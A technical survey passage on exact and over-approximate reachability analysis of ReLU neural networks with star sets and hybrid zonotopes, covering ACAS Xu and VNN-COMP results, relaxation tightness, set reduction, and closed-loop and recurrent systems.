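Stopping at the first violation can save most of the work. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that visits a network's linear regions one by one, without using stars. On the ACAS Xu networks that violate properties 3 and 4, it found a violation in the first region it visited. For property 2, it identified most of the violating networks within 10,000 regions. A MILP solver can also stop at its first violation, so stopping early is mainly an advantage over methods that list every region before checking any.

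A list of stars also stores every piece explicitly, so a program can plot each one or trace it back to the inputs directly. With a hybrid zonotope, the program must first search for the non-empty leaves.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The most common test for exact methods is the set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Tran and colleagues ran exact star enumeration on them. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that star enumeration was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, and over 70 times faster than a version that stored polyhedra.

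The tool paper *NNV* (2020) reports running times for all 45 networks on four processor cores. Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder directly ahead of the aircraft.

| Method | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 42 safe, 3 unsafe, in 1,371 s | 42 safe, 3 unsafe, in 470 s |
| One approximate star | 29 safe, 16 unknown, in 52 s | 32 safe, 13 unknown, in 19 s |
| Plain zonotopes | 2 safe | 1 safe |

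Exact enumeration settled every case, taking on average about 30 seconds per network for property 3 and 10 seconds for property 4. The approximate star was about 25 times faster but left 13 safe networks undecided for property 3 and 10 for property 4.

Properties 1 and 2 are harder because their input set is much wider, restricting the distance and the two speeds but letting both angles take any value. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) found that NNV's exact method was efficient on properties 3 and 4 but failed to finish on others. That paper's own method stores each polytope's corners, edges and faces and how they fit together, and the 2021 review lists it as faster than exact stars. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, implemented star sets in the software library HyPro, and their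 implementation timed out on three networks for property 2.

The two wide properties have the same input set and differ only in their unsafe outputs, so the face-lattice method could reuse the output sets from property 1 for property 2. A hybrid zonotope of the network could also be reused, but the solver would have to search it separately for each property.

None of these papers applies hybrid zonotopes to the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 neurons, so the set would have up to 300 binary factors, slightly more than in Chung and Kousik's largest test. But the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers, while that test used two inputs and three hidden layers, so its MILP times are a poor guide.

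### Which exact methods lead now

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so a perfect score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
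| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | bound propagation with branch-and-bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | a mixture, including bound propagation, stars and MILPs |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | zonotopes with branch-and-bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | logical search with bound propagation |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | stars |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | stars, a Python successor to NNV |
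| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | stars |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the previous year, combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound. No team lists hybrid zonotopes in its tool description.

The scores are only a rough measure of star enumeration. NNV uses the exact method only after searching for counterexamples and trying approximate stars. nnenum ran on CPUs and was entered in 13 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. The organizers also recorded 58 cases in which nnenum gave an incorrect result or no valid counterexample. Even so, the lead is large. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak were on the teams for both nnenum and the newer Vibecheck, which they built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck solved more than twice as many problems as nnenum.

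Branch-and-bound on neurons is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time, so these tools can answer the same questions as exact reachability. They return a verdict and perhaps a counterexample, but no reachable set. Like star enumeration, they split a problem into parts in which some neurons are fixed on or off. For each part, a star tool or a MILP solver solves an LP, while the leading tools compute a valid bound, which takes much less work.

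*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* shows how such a bound works for a constrained zonotope whose constraints are inequalities, Aξ + b ≥ 0. For any list of non-negative multipliers λ, one per constraint,

$$\min_{\xi}\,(c + g^T\xi) \;\ge\; c - \lambda^Tb - \sum_j \left|g_j - (A^T\lambda)_j\right|,$$

where the minimum runs over factors between −1 and 1 that satisfy the constraints. The best choice of λ makes the two sides equal. The program improves λ by gradient ascent and can stop at any time, because every λ gives a correct bound.

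The triangle in the running example is the unit square with the extra constraint −ξ₁ − ξ₂ ≥ 0. To find the largest value of y₁ + y₂, we can minimize −(y₁ + y₂) = −1 − ½ξ₁ − ½ξ₂. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the constraint, the lower bound on this minimum is −1 − 2|λ − ½|. Setting λ = 0 gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, the same bound as for the plain square. The bound tightens to 1.2 at λ = 0.4 and to the exact maximum, 1, at λ = ½. Each step uses only matrix products, with no LP solver, and graphics processors can compute these for thousands of subproblems at once.

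PyRAT also implements hybrid zonotopes, but according to the same paper, they "only scale on small networks for now" because of the MILP. The developers are considering improvements. PyRAT finished third in the competition using its other zonotope formats.

Better bounds don't remove the exponential worst case either. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of its 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and on over 14 percent of the problems for one network.

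α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, still uses the kind of integer program behind the hybrid zonotope. For smaller networks, it can compute a tight range for every neuron by bound propagation and then pass the problem to a MILP solver. A hybrid zonotope could use those ranges in the same way.

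## How can the set be made smaller, and what accuracy is lost?

Each binary factor can double a solver's search, and every generator and equation enlarges the LPs it solves. Some of these factors and equations are redundant, and deleting them leaves the set unchanged. Shrinking the description further requires an over-approximation, usually made by relaxing some or all of the binary factors. For one neuron, no convex over-approximation is tighter than the convex relaxation, but the errors of several neurons combine.

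### One neuron relaxes to a triangle

Suppose a neuron's input v lies between α and β, with α < 0 < β, and h is its output. The 2023 graph by Zhang and colleagues, rewritten so that α is the lower end of the range, is

$$v - h = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\xi_1 + \xi^b), \qquad h = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2),$$

and its slack equations require ξ₁ ≥ −ξ^b and ξ₂ ≥ ξ^b. Let t = (1 − ξ^b)/2, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The conditions become

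$$0 \le h \le t\beta, \qquad (1-t)\,\alpha \le v - h \le 0.$$

Relaxing ξ^b lets t take any value from 0 to 1. Write p = h/β and q = (v − h)/α. Both are at least 0, and the conditions become p ≤ t and q ≤ 1 − t. Some t satisfies them exactly when p + q ≤ 1. Since (v, h) = p(β, β) + q(α, 0), the relaxed set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (β, β) and (α, 0). Its base has length −α and its height is β, so its area is −αβ/2.

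The triangle is the convex hull of the neuron's graph, so every convex set that contains the graph also contains the triangle. Looser bounds make the triangle larger.

### Two neurons can lose much more

If two neurons both compute max(x, 0) for x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, h₁ − h₂, the true output is always 0. At x = 0, however, the triangle relaxation allows each neuron any output from 0 to ½. It doesn't require the two outputs to be equal, so their difference can be anything from −½ to ½.

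The exact hybrid zonotope has no such error, because each choice of the binary factors fixes both outputs as functions of x. The relaxation is as tight as possible for each neuron on its own, but it loses the relationship between the two. The convex hull of the true pairs (h₁, h₂) is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The relaxed set of pairs is a quadrilateral of area ½ with corners (0, 0), (½, 0), (1, 1) and (0, ½).

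### Does cutting and rejoining give the convex hull?

Zhang and Xu's 2022 construction cuts the set at each unstable neuron and rejoins the halves with Bird and Jain's union. In Theorem 2, they state that relaxing all the binary factors of a set built this way gives its convex hull. They point out that this does not hold for hybrid zonotopes in general.

The theorem relies on a correct lemma about the union of two constrained zonotopes, Z and W. Let t = (1 + ξ^u)/2, where ξ^u is the switch that selects Z or W. The union's equations limit the factors of Z to [−t, t] and those of W to [t − 1, 1 − t], and scale the right-hand sides and centres to match. The relaxed set therefore consists of the points tz + (1 − t)w, with z in Z and w in W, which form exactly the convex hull of Z and W.

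The two identical neurons show what happens when a second neuron follows:

1. The affine map sends x to (x, x), which gives the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1).
2. The program cuts at the first neuron. The half where it is on is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the other half the ReLU sets the first coordinate to 0, which leaves the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 0).
3. The program joins the two segments. By the lemma, relaxing the switch gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1).
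4. The program cuts at the second neuron. In the relaxed set, this cut divides the triangle along the horizontal axis. The side from (0, −1) to (1, 1) crosses the axis at (½, 0), so the upper part has corners (0, 0), (½, 0) and (1, 1).
5. The lower part has corners (0, 0), (0, −1) and (½, 0). Setting its second coordinate to 0 flattens it to the segment from (0, 0) to (½, 0).
6. The program joins the two parts. Relaxing everything gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (½, 0) and (1, 1).

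The network's true outputs form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is its own convex hull. The point (½, 0) lies outside it, so the theorem is false as stated. Setting the first switch halfway produces this point by averaging (1, 1), from x = 1, with (0, −1), from x = −1. Its second coordinate is 0, so it satisfies the constraints on both sides of the next cut.

The proof writes the final set as a union of N constrained zonotopes and applies the lemma N − 1 times, each time replacing a union of two pieces by its hull. This is a mistake because the program also cuts the set between unions, and the lemma doesn't cover cuts. If R is the set before a cut and H is the half-space, the relaxation contains conv(R) ∩ H, which can be larger than conv(R ∩ H). In the fourth step, for example, R is a bent line whose part below the axis is a vertical segment, while the part of conv(R) below the axis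 is a triangle.

Several things remain true:

- The relaxed set always contains the hull, so a proof of safety that uses it is valid.
- The relaxation does equal the hull if only one neuron in the network is unstable, because no cut follows the only union. An example in the 2022 preprint has a single binary factor, so it couldn't expose the problem.
- The set with its binary factors in place is still exact.

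Even here, cutting and rejoining gives a tighter relaxation than using one graph per neuron. The difference h₁ − h₂ runs from 0 to ½ instead of from −½ to ½, and the relaxed set has half the area. However, cutting and rejoining requires a set of size (82, 3, 78) instead of (9, 2, 6).

The error matters to users who expect a hull, because a true hull gives the exact answer to any question about a single linear inequality, such as whether h₁ − h₂ can reach ¼. The relaxed set wrongly includes points where it does. Zhang and Xu also tested their relaxation, combined with other reductions, on the vehicle model. The result exceeded the exact set by 0.08 times its size, compared with 0.20 for their older convex approximation. They describe the result as the convex hull, which the theorem can't guarantee. The relaxed run also took longer than the exact one, 0.079 seconds against 0.062.

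### Sharp hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is sharp if its convex relaxation equals its convex hull. Sharpness depends on how the set is described, since two descriptions of the same set can have different relaxations. Both descriptions of the L from the running example are sharp, because both relax to the triangle, which is the L's convex hull. The pair of identical neurons has a description that is not sharp.

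According to *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, affine maps, Cartesian products and Minkowski sums preserve sharpness, but intersections often don't, which explains both failures above. The graph of a single ReLU is sharp, and so is the product of many such graphs. The network's set loses its sharpness when link equations connect the layers, because each link is an intersection. In the 2022 construction, the cuts are the intersections that cause the loss.

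For a union, the rule α ≤ λ_i for every factor α of set i freezes the sets that the union doesn't select and preserves sharpness. One version of the paper gives a shorter rule, with a single inequality per set, and claims that it is also sharp. A small example contradicts this. Join the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], whose two factors are its coordinates, to the single point (5, 5). With both selectors at ½, the shorter rule requires only that the square's two factors add up to at most 1. Choosing 1 and 0 gives the point (3.5, 2.5), which lies outside the hull because the hull extends horizontally only to 3 at that height.

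The paper also plots an example in which Bird and Jain's union of two sharp sets isn't sharp. One possible cause is the shortcut of not freezing factors that have zero generators. For example, suppose the segment [0, 1], obtained by cutting [−1, 1] at 0, is joined to the point 0. If the program leaves the cut's slack factor free, the relaxed union extends from −⅓ to 1, although the hull is [0, 1]. The shortcut doesn't change the exact set, but it makes the relaxation larger, so the lemma behind Theorem 2 needs the full formula.

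### The reformulation-linearization technique

The reformulation-linearization technique makes any hybrid zonotope sharp. Sherali and Adams developed it for integer programs in the 1990s, and *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* applies it to hybrid zonotopes. It multiplies constraints together to recover relationships that the relaxation loses:

1. Rescale the factors so that continuous ones run from 0 to 1 and binary ones are 0 or 1.
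2. Choose a level d between 1 and n_b. Multiply every constraint by products of up to d terms, where each term is a binary variable δ or its complement 1 − δ.
3. Simplify with δ² = δ, which holds because δ is 0 or 1.
4. Replace each remaining product of variables by a new continuous variable, so that the constraints become linear again.

Higher levels give smaller relaxations, and level n_b always gives the convex hull. At every level, restoring the binary restrictions recovers the original set.

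The first level is enough for the two identical neurons. The on/off constraints for the first neuron are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ δ₁ and h₁ ≤ x + 1 − δ₁. The new variables p, q and r replace the products xδ₁, h₂δ₁ and h₁δ₁.

- Multiplying 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ δ₁ by 1 − δ₁ gives 0 ≤ h₁ − r ≤ 0, so h₁ = r.
- Multiplying x ≤ h₁ ≤ x + 1 − δ₁ by δ₁ gives p ≤ r ≤ p, so h₁ = p.
- Multiplying h₂ ≥ x by δ₁ gives q ≥ p. Multiplying h₂ ≥ 0 by 1 − δ₁ gives h₂ ≥ q. Together they give h₂ ≥ h₁.

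The same steps with δ₂ give h₁ ≥ h₂, so the two outputs are equal. This removes the false outputs, even though δ₁ and δ₂ can still take intermediate values.

The number of products grows quickly. At level n_b, a set of size (n_g, n_b, n_c) becomes a sharp set of size

$$\big(2^{n_b}(3n_g + 1) - n_b - 1,\;\; n_b,\;\; 2^{n_b}(2n_g + n_c)\big).$$

*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* tests this on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained to imitate a hilly surface. The set of interest contains all inputs whose output is at least 0.5, which could represent obstacles on a map. Its relaxation is the entire input square, so it gives no information. The results were:

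| Description | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83 | 20 | 71 |
| After exact removal of redundancy | 21 | 5 | 14 |
| First level (d = 1) | 1,118 | 5 | 504 |
| Sharp (d = 5) | 2,042 | 5 | 1,792 |
| Convex hull, a constrained zonotope | 2,047 | 0 | 1,792 |

Relaxing the sharp set's five binary factors to continuous ones gives the convex hull, with size (2047, 1792). The first level's relaxation is much smaller and has only 3.2 percent more area than the hull. About half of the first level's generators are unnecessary, because the paper's formula includes products that don't appear until higher levels.

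Removing redundancy first was essential, because the formula otherwise gives about 262 million generators and 249 million equations. With five binary factors left, the set has at most 32 leaves, so a program could list them and compute their hull directly. The low levels look more useful, because they can tighten a solver's relaxation when there are too many leaves to list.

### Removing redundancy without changing the set

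The step from (83, 20, 71) to (21, 5, 14) loses no accuracy. It uses a technique from Bird's thesis that finds binary factors the set doesn't need. If a factor has the same value in every non-empty leaf, it can be replaced by a constant. If two factors are always equal, one can replace the other. The technique has to search for the non-empty leaves to find these factors, so it does in advance some of the work that a solver would otherwise do.

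Using fewer binary factors doesn't always tighten the relaxation. The two identical neurons can share one binary factor without changing the exact set. But when the program relaxes the shared factor to its middle value, each neuron can still output anything from 0 to ½ at x = 0, and the difference between their outputs still ranges from −½ to ½.

Continuous generators can also be redundant. Zhang and Xu stack each column of G^c on top of the matching column of A^c. If two stacked columns are parallel, their factors appear in the same proportion throughout, so one longer generator can replace both. For example, if a set depends on two factors only through ξ₁ + 2ξ₂, which takes every value from −3 to 3, then 3ξ covers the same range with one factor. Binary factors only shift the centre and the right-hand sides of the constraints, so a merger that is valid for one leaf is valid for all.

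The test for removing a factor and an equation together also carries over from constrained zonotopes. Zhang and Xu also remove pairs that fail the test, which enlarges the set. At each step, they choose the pair whose removal moves the set's boundary the least.

### Cheaper bounds

Computing exact ranges takes two MILPs per neuron, so the colour-image classifier with 62,464 neurons would need almost 125,000 MILPs before any analysis of its output. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* and the 2025 study of convolutional networks by Zhang and Xu use CROWN to compute the ranges instead.

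CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the bound depends only on the input. For the difference h₁ − h₂ of the identical neurons, the upper line for h₁ is the top edge of the triangle, ½(x + 1). The lower line for h₂ can be λx for any slope λ between 0 and 1. This gives

$$h_1 - h_2 \le \tfrac12 + (\tfrac12 - \lambda)x.$$

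With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the largest value over all x is 1. With λ = ½ it is ½, the same as for the fully relaxed hybrid zonotope. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

Ranges from CROWN are usually wider than the true ones. The hybrid zonotope stays exact, as it does with any valid bounds, but its relaxation is looser and some stable neurons get a binary factor they don't need. The extra width affects the set itself only if the program also uses the ranges to simplify the network, as the methods below do.

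### Relaxing only some neurons

A program can relax the neurons whose triangles are thin and keep the others exact. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024) choose a threshold γ between 0 and 1 and replace a neuron's graph with its triangle if |α|/β or β/|α| is at most γ, where [α, β] is the neuron's input range. When γ is small, the relaxed neurons are either on or off for nearly their whole range. Setting γ = 0 relaxes no neurons, and γ = 1 relaxes all of them.

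The ratio ignores the scale of the numbers, and the user can't tell in advance how many binary factors will remain. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) addresses both problems. The user sets a budget of N_b binary factors. The program ranks all unstable neurons in the network by the area of their triangles, −αβ/2, keeps the N_b largest exact and relaxes the rest. The two rules can disagree completely:

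| Range of the neuron's input | Smaller end divided by larger end | Triangle area | Rule with γ = 0.5 | Budget of one binary factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | relaxed | relaxed |
| −10 to 100 | 0.1 | 500 | relaxed | exact |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | exact | relaxed |

As the budget grows, the computed set shrinks or stays the same, and it becomes exact once the budget covers every unstable neuron. Triangle area is only a heuristic, since a neuron with a large triangle may have tiny outgoing weights and hardly affect the output. The paper notes that other scores from the verification literature could replace it.

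Relaxing neurons shortens the search but doesn't shrink the matrices. The 2026 method turns each relaxed binary generator into a continuous one, so U unstable neurons still add 5U generators in total and 3U equations. A triangle, like the one around the L, takes only three generators and one equation, so storing it directly would save two generators and one equation per relaxed neuron.

### Removing neurons

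To shrink the matrices substantially, a program can remove neurons and add an interval wide enough to cover whatever they contributed. The 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues solves a MILP for each layer to find groups of neurons whose outputs all stay within a narrow interval. In the 2025 study, Zhang and Xu use a simpler rule that needs no solver:

1. Find the range of the neuron's output with CROWN.
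2. Add up the absolute values of the neuron's outgoing weights and multiply the sum by the width of that range. This is the total width the neuron can add to the inputs of the next layer.
3. If the result is at most ρ, a limit set by the user, remove the neuron and add its possible contributions to the biases of the next layer as intervals.

For example, a neuron whose output runs from 0 to 0.01, with outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.3, has a score of (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.01 = 0.008. If ρ = 0.01, the program removes it. One neuron in the next layer then gets an extra term between 0 and 0.005, and another gets a term between −0.003 and 0.

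Neurons that are always off score 0, so the program removes them even when ρ = 0, and the set stays exact. For larger ρ, the total width added to the next layer is at most ρ times the number of removed neurons, which can be large when a layer has thousands. Removal also discards the dependence of the neuron's output on the input. If a program removed both identical neurons, their difference could be anything from −1 to 1, twice the range that the triangles allow.

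### Tests on image classifiers

Zhang and Xu combined CROWN bounds, neuron removal and the γ rule in the 2025 study. They first tested the combination on two convolutional networks that recognize handwritten MNIST digits. Each test used 1,000 random images and let every pixel at or above a brightness threshold take any value in a dark range. An image counts as verified if the correct digit has the highest score throughout the computed set. For comparison, they ran α-CROWN with its default settings.

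| Network | Pixels that may change (scale to 255) | New range of these pixels | Verified: hybrid zonotope | Verified: α-CROWN | Time: hybrid zonotope | Time: α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 and above | 0 to 2.55 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.51 s | 0.26 s |
| Small | 230 and above | 0 to 3.83 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.71 s | 0.34 s |
| Small | 200 and above | 0 to 12.75 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.75 s | 0.59 s |
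| Large | 245 and above | 0 to 2.55 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.81 s | 0.32 s |
| Large | 230 and above | 0 to 3.83 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Large | 200 and above | 0 to 12.75 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.60 s | 0.66 s |

All of these runs compute over-approximations. The method gives the exact reachable set only when ρ and γ are both 0, and Zhang and Xu don't state the values they used. The images that neither method verified may include misclassified images, vulnerable images, and safe images that the over-approximation couldn't verify. The paper doesn't separate these groups.

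The hybrid zonotope's advantage over α-CROWN is small and appears mainly for the largest changes. There, the method verified 13 more images in 1,000 on the small network, taking about three times as long, and 21 more on the large one, taking about five and a half times as long. The comparison may also have put α-CROWN at a disadvantage. Zhang and Xu write that α-CROWN represents the reachable set as intervals. If they compared separate intervals for the ten scores, the test ignored how the scores move together. α-CROWN can also bound the difference between two scores directly, which is usually tighter. The study didn't include a complete verifier, such as α,β-CROWN with branch-and-bound, which would have shown how many of the remaining images were safe.

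The other test used the classifier with 62,464 neurons, trained on colour images from CIFAR-10. Each pixel could change by up to 0.001 or 0.01. Zhang and Xu report that their rule removed 90 percent of the neurons in each layer, but the last hidden layer kept 269 of its 512 neurons under the larger change. By their counts, 3,295 neurons remained in total for the smaller change and 3,812 for the larger, so the rule removed about 94 percent overall.

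Removing the neurons and building the set took 3.19 seconds on average. The paper doesn't say how many images the method verified, how large the resulting sets were, or how much wider they were than the true reachable sets. Some of the remaining neurons are probably stable or relaxed, but if most kept a binary factor, the set would have thousands of binary factors, compared with 240 in the largest MILP check by Chung and Kousik.

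## What does one hybrid zonotope add for feedback loops and training?

An over-approximation that is good enough for one pass through a network can become useless in a control loop, because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. Exact sets avoid this build-up, but the computation must track which control belongs to which state. The network's graph, the set of its input-output pairs, stores that link, so one graph is enough to compute both which states a loop can reach and which states lead to a given region. The same equations also measure how close a network is to an unsafe output, which training can use as a signal.

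### Forward steps

Take a system with n state variables and a ReLU controller π with N neurons:

$$x_{k+1} = A_d\,x_k + B_d\,\pi(x_k).$$

A Minkowski sum of the two terms pairs each state with controls that the network computes for other states. Zhang and Xu avoided this in 2022 with exact forward sets in hybrid zonotope form, but their construction could grow exponentially. Ortiz and colleagues use the graph F, the set of pairs (x, π(x)). Let R_k be the set of states the loop can reach at step k. Intersecting F with R_k on the state coordinates leaves exactly the pairs whose state is in R_k, and multiplying each pair by [A_d B_d] gives its next state:

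$$R_{k+1} = \begin{bmatrix} A_d & B_d\end{bmatrix}\left(F \cap_{[I\;\,0]} R_k\right).$$

Both operations are exact, so R_{k+1} is too.

In the earlier example, x lies between −1 and 1, the control is u = −max(x, 0) and the next state is x + u. The ReLU graph of Ortiz and colleagues with a = 1 gives x = ½(ξ₁ + ξ₂) and u = −½(1 + ξ₁), so ξ₁ cancels and the next state is ½(ξ₂ − 1). This equals 0 when the neuron is on and ranges from −1 to 0 when it is off.

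Each step adds N binary factors, n + 3N equations and, as Ortiz and colleagues count them, 4N continuous generators. The input box of F adds n more generators. The size therefore grows linearly with the number of steps.

F has to cover every state the loop visits, not just the starting set. Otherwise all later sets miss reachable states, as they do when the neuron bound a is too small. Solving two MILPs per coordinate of R_k would detect this.

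### Five steps of a double integrator

Ortiz and colleagues tried the forward step on a double integrator with a time step of one second. The controller is the 12-neuron network from the earlier examples. They trained it on 10,201 grid points to imitate model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem at each time step. Starting positions range from 2.5 to 3 and starting velocities from −0.25 to 0.25.

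Each of the eight feasible combinations of the fifth set's 60 binary factors corresponds to a sequence of five linear control laws, one per step. Ortiz and colleagues stack the states from all the steps into one vector, (x₀, x₁, …, x₅), to see which starting states follow which sequence. The stacked set needs no new factors, because each state is an affine function of factors already in the fifth set. The constraints from the later steps divide the starting box into parts, one for each sequence.

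Their formula for the stacked set counts each step's equations separately, which gives 570 here. But each step's equations include those of all earlier steps, so 190 are enough.

In Ortiz and colleagues' plot, all the states at step five lie inside the goal box, where position and velocity are both between −0.25 and 0.25. They note that a MILP could prove this.

### From a few steps to all steps

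A proof about five steps doesn't cover the sixth. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (Silva and Silvestre, 2026) shows how to cover later steps too, for a spacecraft that starts 1,400 to 2,000 metres behind its target. The spacecraft uses a model predictive controller rather than a neural network, but its control is also a piecewise affine function of the state, so a hybrid zonotope can store its graph. The forward step is the same as above.

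Near the docking point, the controller reduces to a single linear formula. Within that region, Silva and Silvestre compute a smaller set that the spacecraft never leaves once it enters. They then run the exact forward steps until the whole reachable set lies inside this smaller set, which happens after four steps. From then on, the linear formula applies at every step.

They also allow for disturbances, such as errors in the model of the orbit. A Minkowski sum is the right operation here because the disturbance doesn't depend on the state. The sum adds continuous generators but no binary ones. With disturbances five times as large as those they measured, a position error of 10 to 16 metres per step, containment takes six steps instead of four.

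The same argument should work for a ReLU network if the target state lies inside one of its linear regions and the loop is stable there. Each step still takes a lot of computation, because every inequality in the controller's optimization problem adds a binary factor. Silva and Silvestre therefore keep the number of inequalities small.

### Backward steps

The backward reachable set of a target T contains the states from which the loop enters T. Computing it seems to require inverting the network, which is impossible because a ReLU sends every negative number to 0. With the graph, no inverse is necessary. Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs (x, u) whose next state lies in T, then drop u:

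$$P(T) = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0\end{bmatrix}\left(F \cap_{[A_d\;B_d]} T\right).$$

Compared with the forward step, the two matrices have simply swapped roles.

If the target in the small example is [−0.1, 0.1], the intersection adds the equation ½(ξ₂ − 1) = 0.1γ, where γ is the target's factor. When the neuron is on, ξ₂ = 1 and γ = 0, so x can be anything from 0 to 1. When it is off, x = 0.1γ, which must be between −0.1 and 0. The backward set is therefore [−0.1, 1], which is correct because every positive state moves to 0.

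Applying the formula repeatedly gives the states that reach T in two, three or more steps. If F covers a box of states, each step adds n + 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and n + 3N equations. The loop avoids an unsafe region for k steps if and only if the starting set does not intersect any of the region's k backward sets. Checking this requires solving k MILPs. The formula only accounts for trajectories that stay inside the domain of F, so the domain has to be large enough.

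Zhang and colleagues tested this on a double integrator whose controller has hidden layers of ten and five neurons. Limiting the control to values between −1 and 1 adds two neurons, so N = 17. The fifth backward set has size (352, 85, 265). Computing the five sets took 0.045 seconds, and solving the MILPs, which proved the loop safe, took 0.639 seconds. The domain was the box from −40 to 40 in both coordinates, which is large enough because no trajectory from the starting set gets beyond position 16 in five steps, even at full acceleration.

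They also ran two methods that enclose each backward set in a box by solving LPs. These took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds, and both raised a false alarm. The exact method gave the right answer here in no more time, although the times are not strictly comparable because one side ran in MATLAB and the other in Python. In another test, on a ground robot with four state variables, the fifth set had 95 binary factors, and its MILPs took 0.745 seconds. Both networks are tiny, however, and the tests stop at five steps.

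Zhang and colleagues suggest relaxing the binary factors to shorten the search. They call the result the tightest convex relaxation, but that claim relies on the 2022 theorem, which is false as stated.

### Nonlinear plants

Most machines don't obey linear equations, and a set with flat faces can't represent a curve exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore keep the network exact and enclose only the plant. If the next state is y = f(x, u), they build a hybrid zonotope H that contains every triple (x, u, y) on the graph of f, plus a margin. The backward set consists of the states x for which some u and y satisfy three conditions at once:

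- (x, u) is in the network's graph F.
- (x, u, y) is in H.
- y is in the target.

Generalized intersections impose all three, so the result is again a hybrid zonotope in closed form.

To build H, they break f into functions of one variable and approximate each one between K breakpoints. One method, based on special ordered sets (SOS), joins the breakpoints with straight segments and thickens them everywhere by the largest error. The other uses the tool OVERT, which places separate piecewise linear bounds above and below the curve, so that the margin is narrow where the curve is nearly straight. OVERT is usually tighter, but its sets are larger:

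| Method | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations | Size for K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 2K + 2 | K − 1 | K + 4 | (22, 9, 14) |
| OVERT | 4K − 4 | K − 1 | 2K | (36, 9, 20) |

The test system is a Duffing oscillator with the cubic term −0.3x₁³, controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons. Nine straight segments, with ten evenly spaced breakpoints between −2 and 1.1, approximate the cubic term. Each step thus has up to 15 binary factors from the network and nine from the cubic term. The segments differ from the cubic term by up to about 0.05, which is half the width of the 0.1-wide target box, so the first backward sets are loose.

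Zhang and colleagues reduce this with a refinement step. They use MILPs to find the tightest box around the backward set, rebuild H over that box alone, and repeat the computation. The number of breakpoints stays the same, so the set's representation doesn't grow, and halving the box's width cuts the error of a straight segment to about a quarter. In their example, one round of refinement was enough, and further rounds only added time.

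The method also handles activation functions that aren't piecewise linear by replacing the ReLU graph with an enclosure of the activation curve. It has been applied to a network with ten tanh neurons. In all these cases the result is an over-approximation.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has a memory. Each layer computes its output from its current input and its own output at the previous time step:

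$$h_t = \max(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + v,\; 0).$$

The inputs h_{t−1} and x_t both depend on the starting state x₁. A Cartesian product of their sets would include pairs that combine the memory of one trajectory with the input of another.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* solves this by merging the constraints that the two sets share. In the construction, the set Y of the later quantity inherits all the factors and equations of the set Z of the earlier one, and lists them first. The constrained product stacks the two sets over a single list of factors and keeps only the equations of Y:

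$$C(Z, Y) = \left\langle \begin{bmatrix} G^c_z \;\; 0 \\ G^c_y \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} G^b_z \;\; 0 \\ G^b_y \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} c_z \\ c_y \end{bmatrix}, A^c_y, A^b_y, b_y \right\rangle.$$

Each point in the result pairs two quantities from the same starting state, and the result is no larger than Y. The stacked vector of Ortiz and colleagues allows this saving, but their formula doesn't use it.

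The method pushes a domain of starting states through the layers and time steps in this way. It ends with the state-pair set S_t, which contains every pair (x₁, x_t) of a starting state and the state at time t. One object then answers both questions:

$$R_t(X_1) = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I\end{bmatrix}\left(S_t \cap_{[I\;\,0]} X_1\right), \qquad P_t(T) = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0\end{bmatrix}\left(S_t \cap_{[0\;\,I]} T\right).$$

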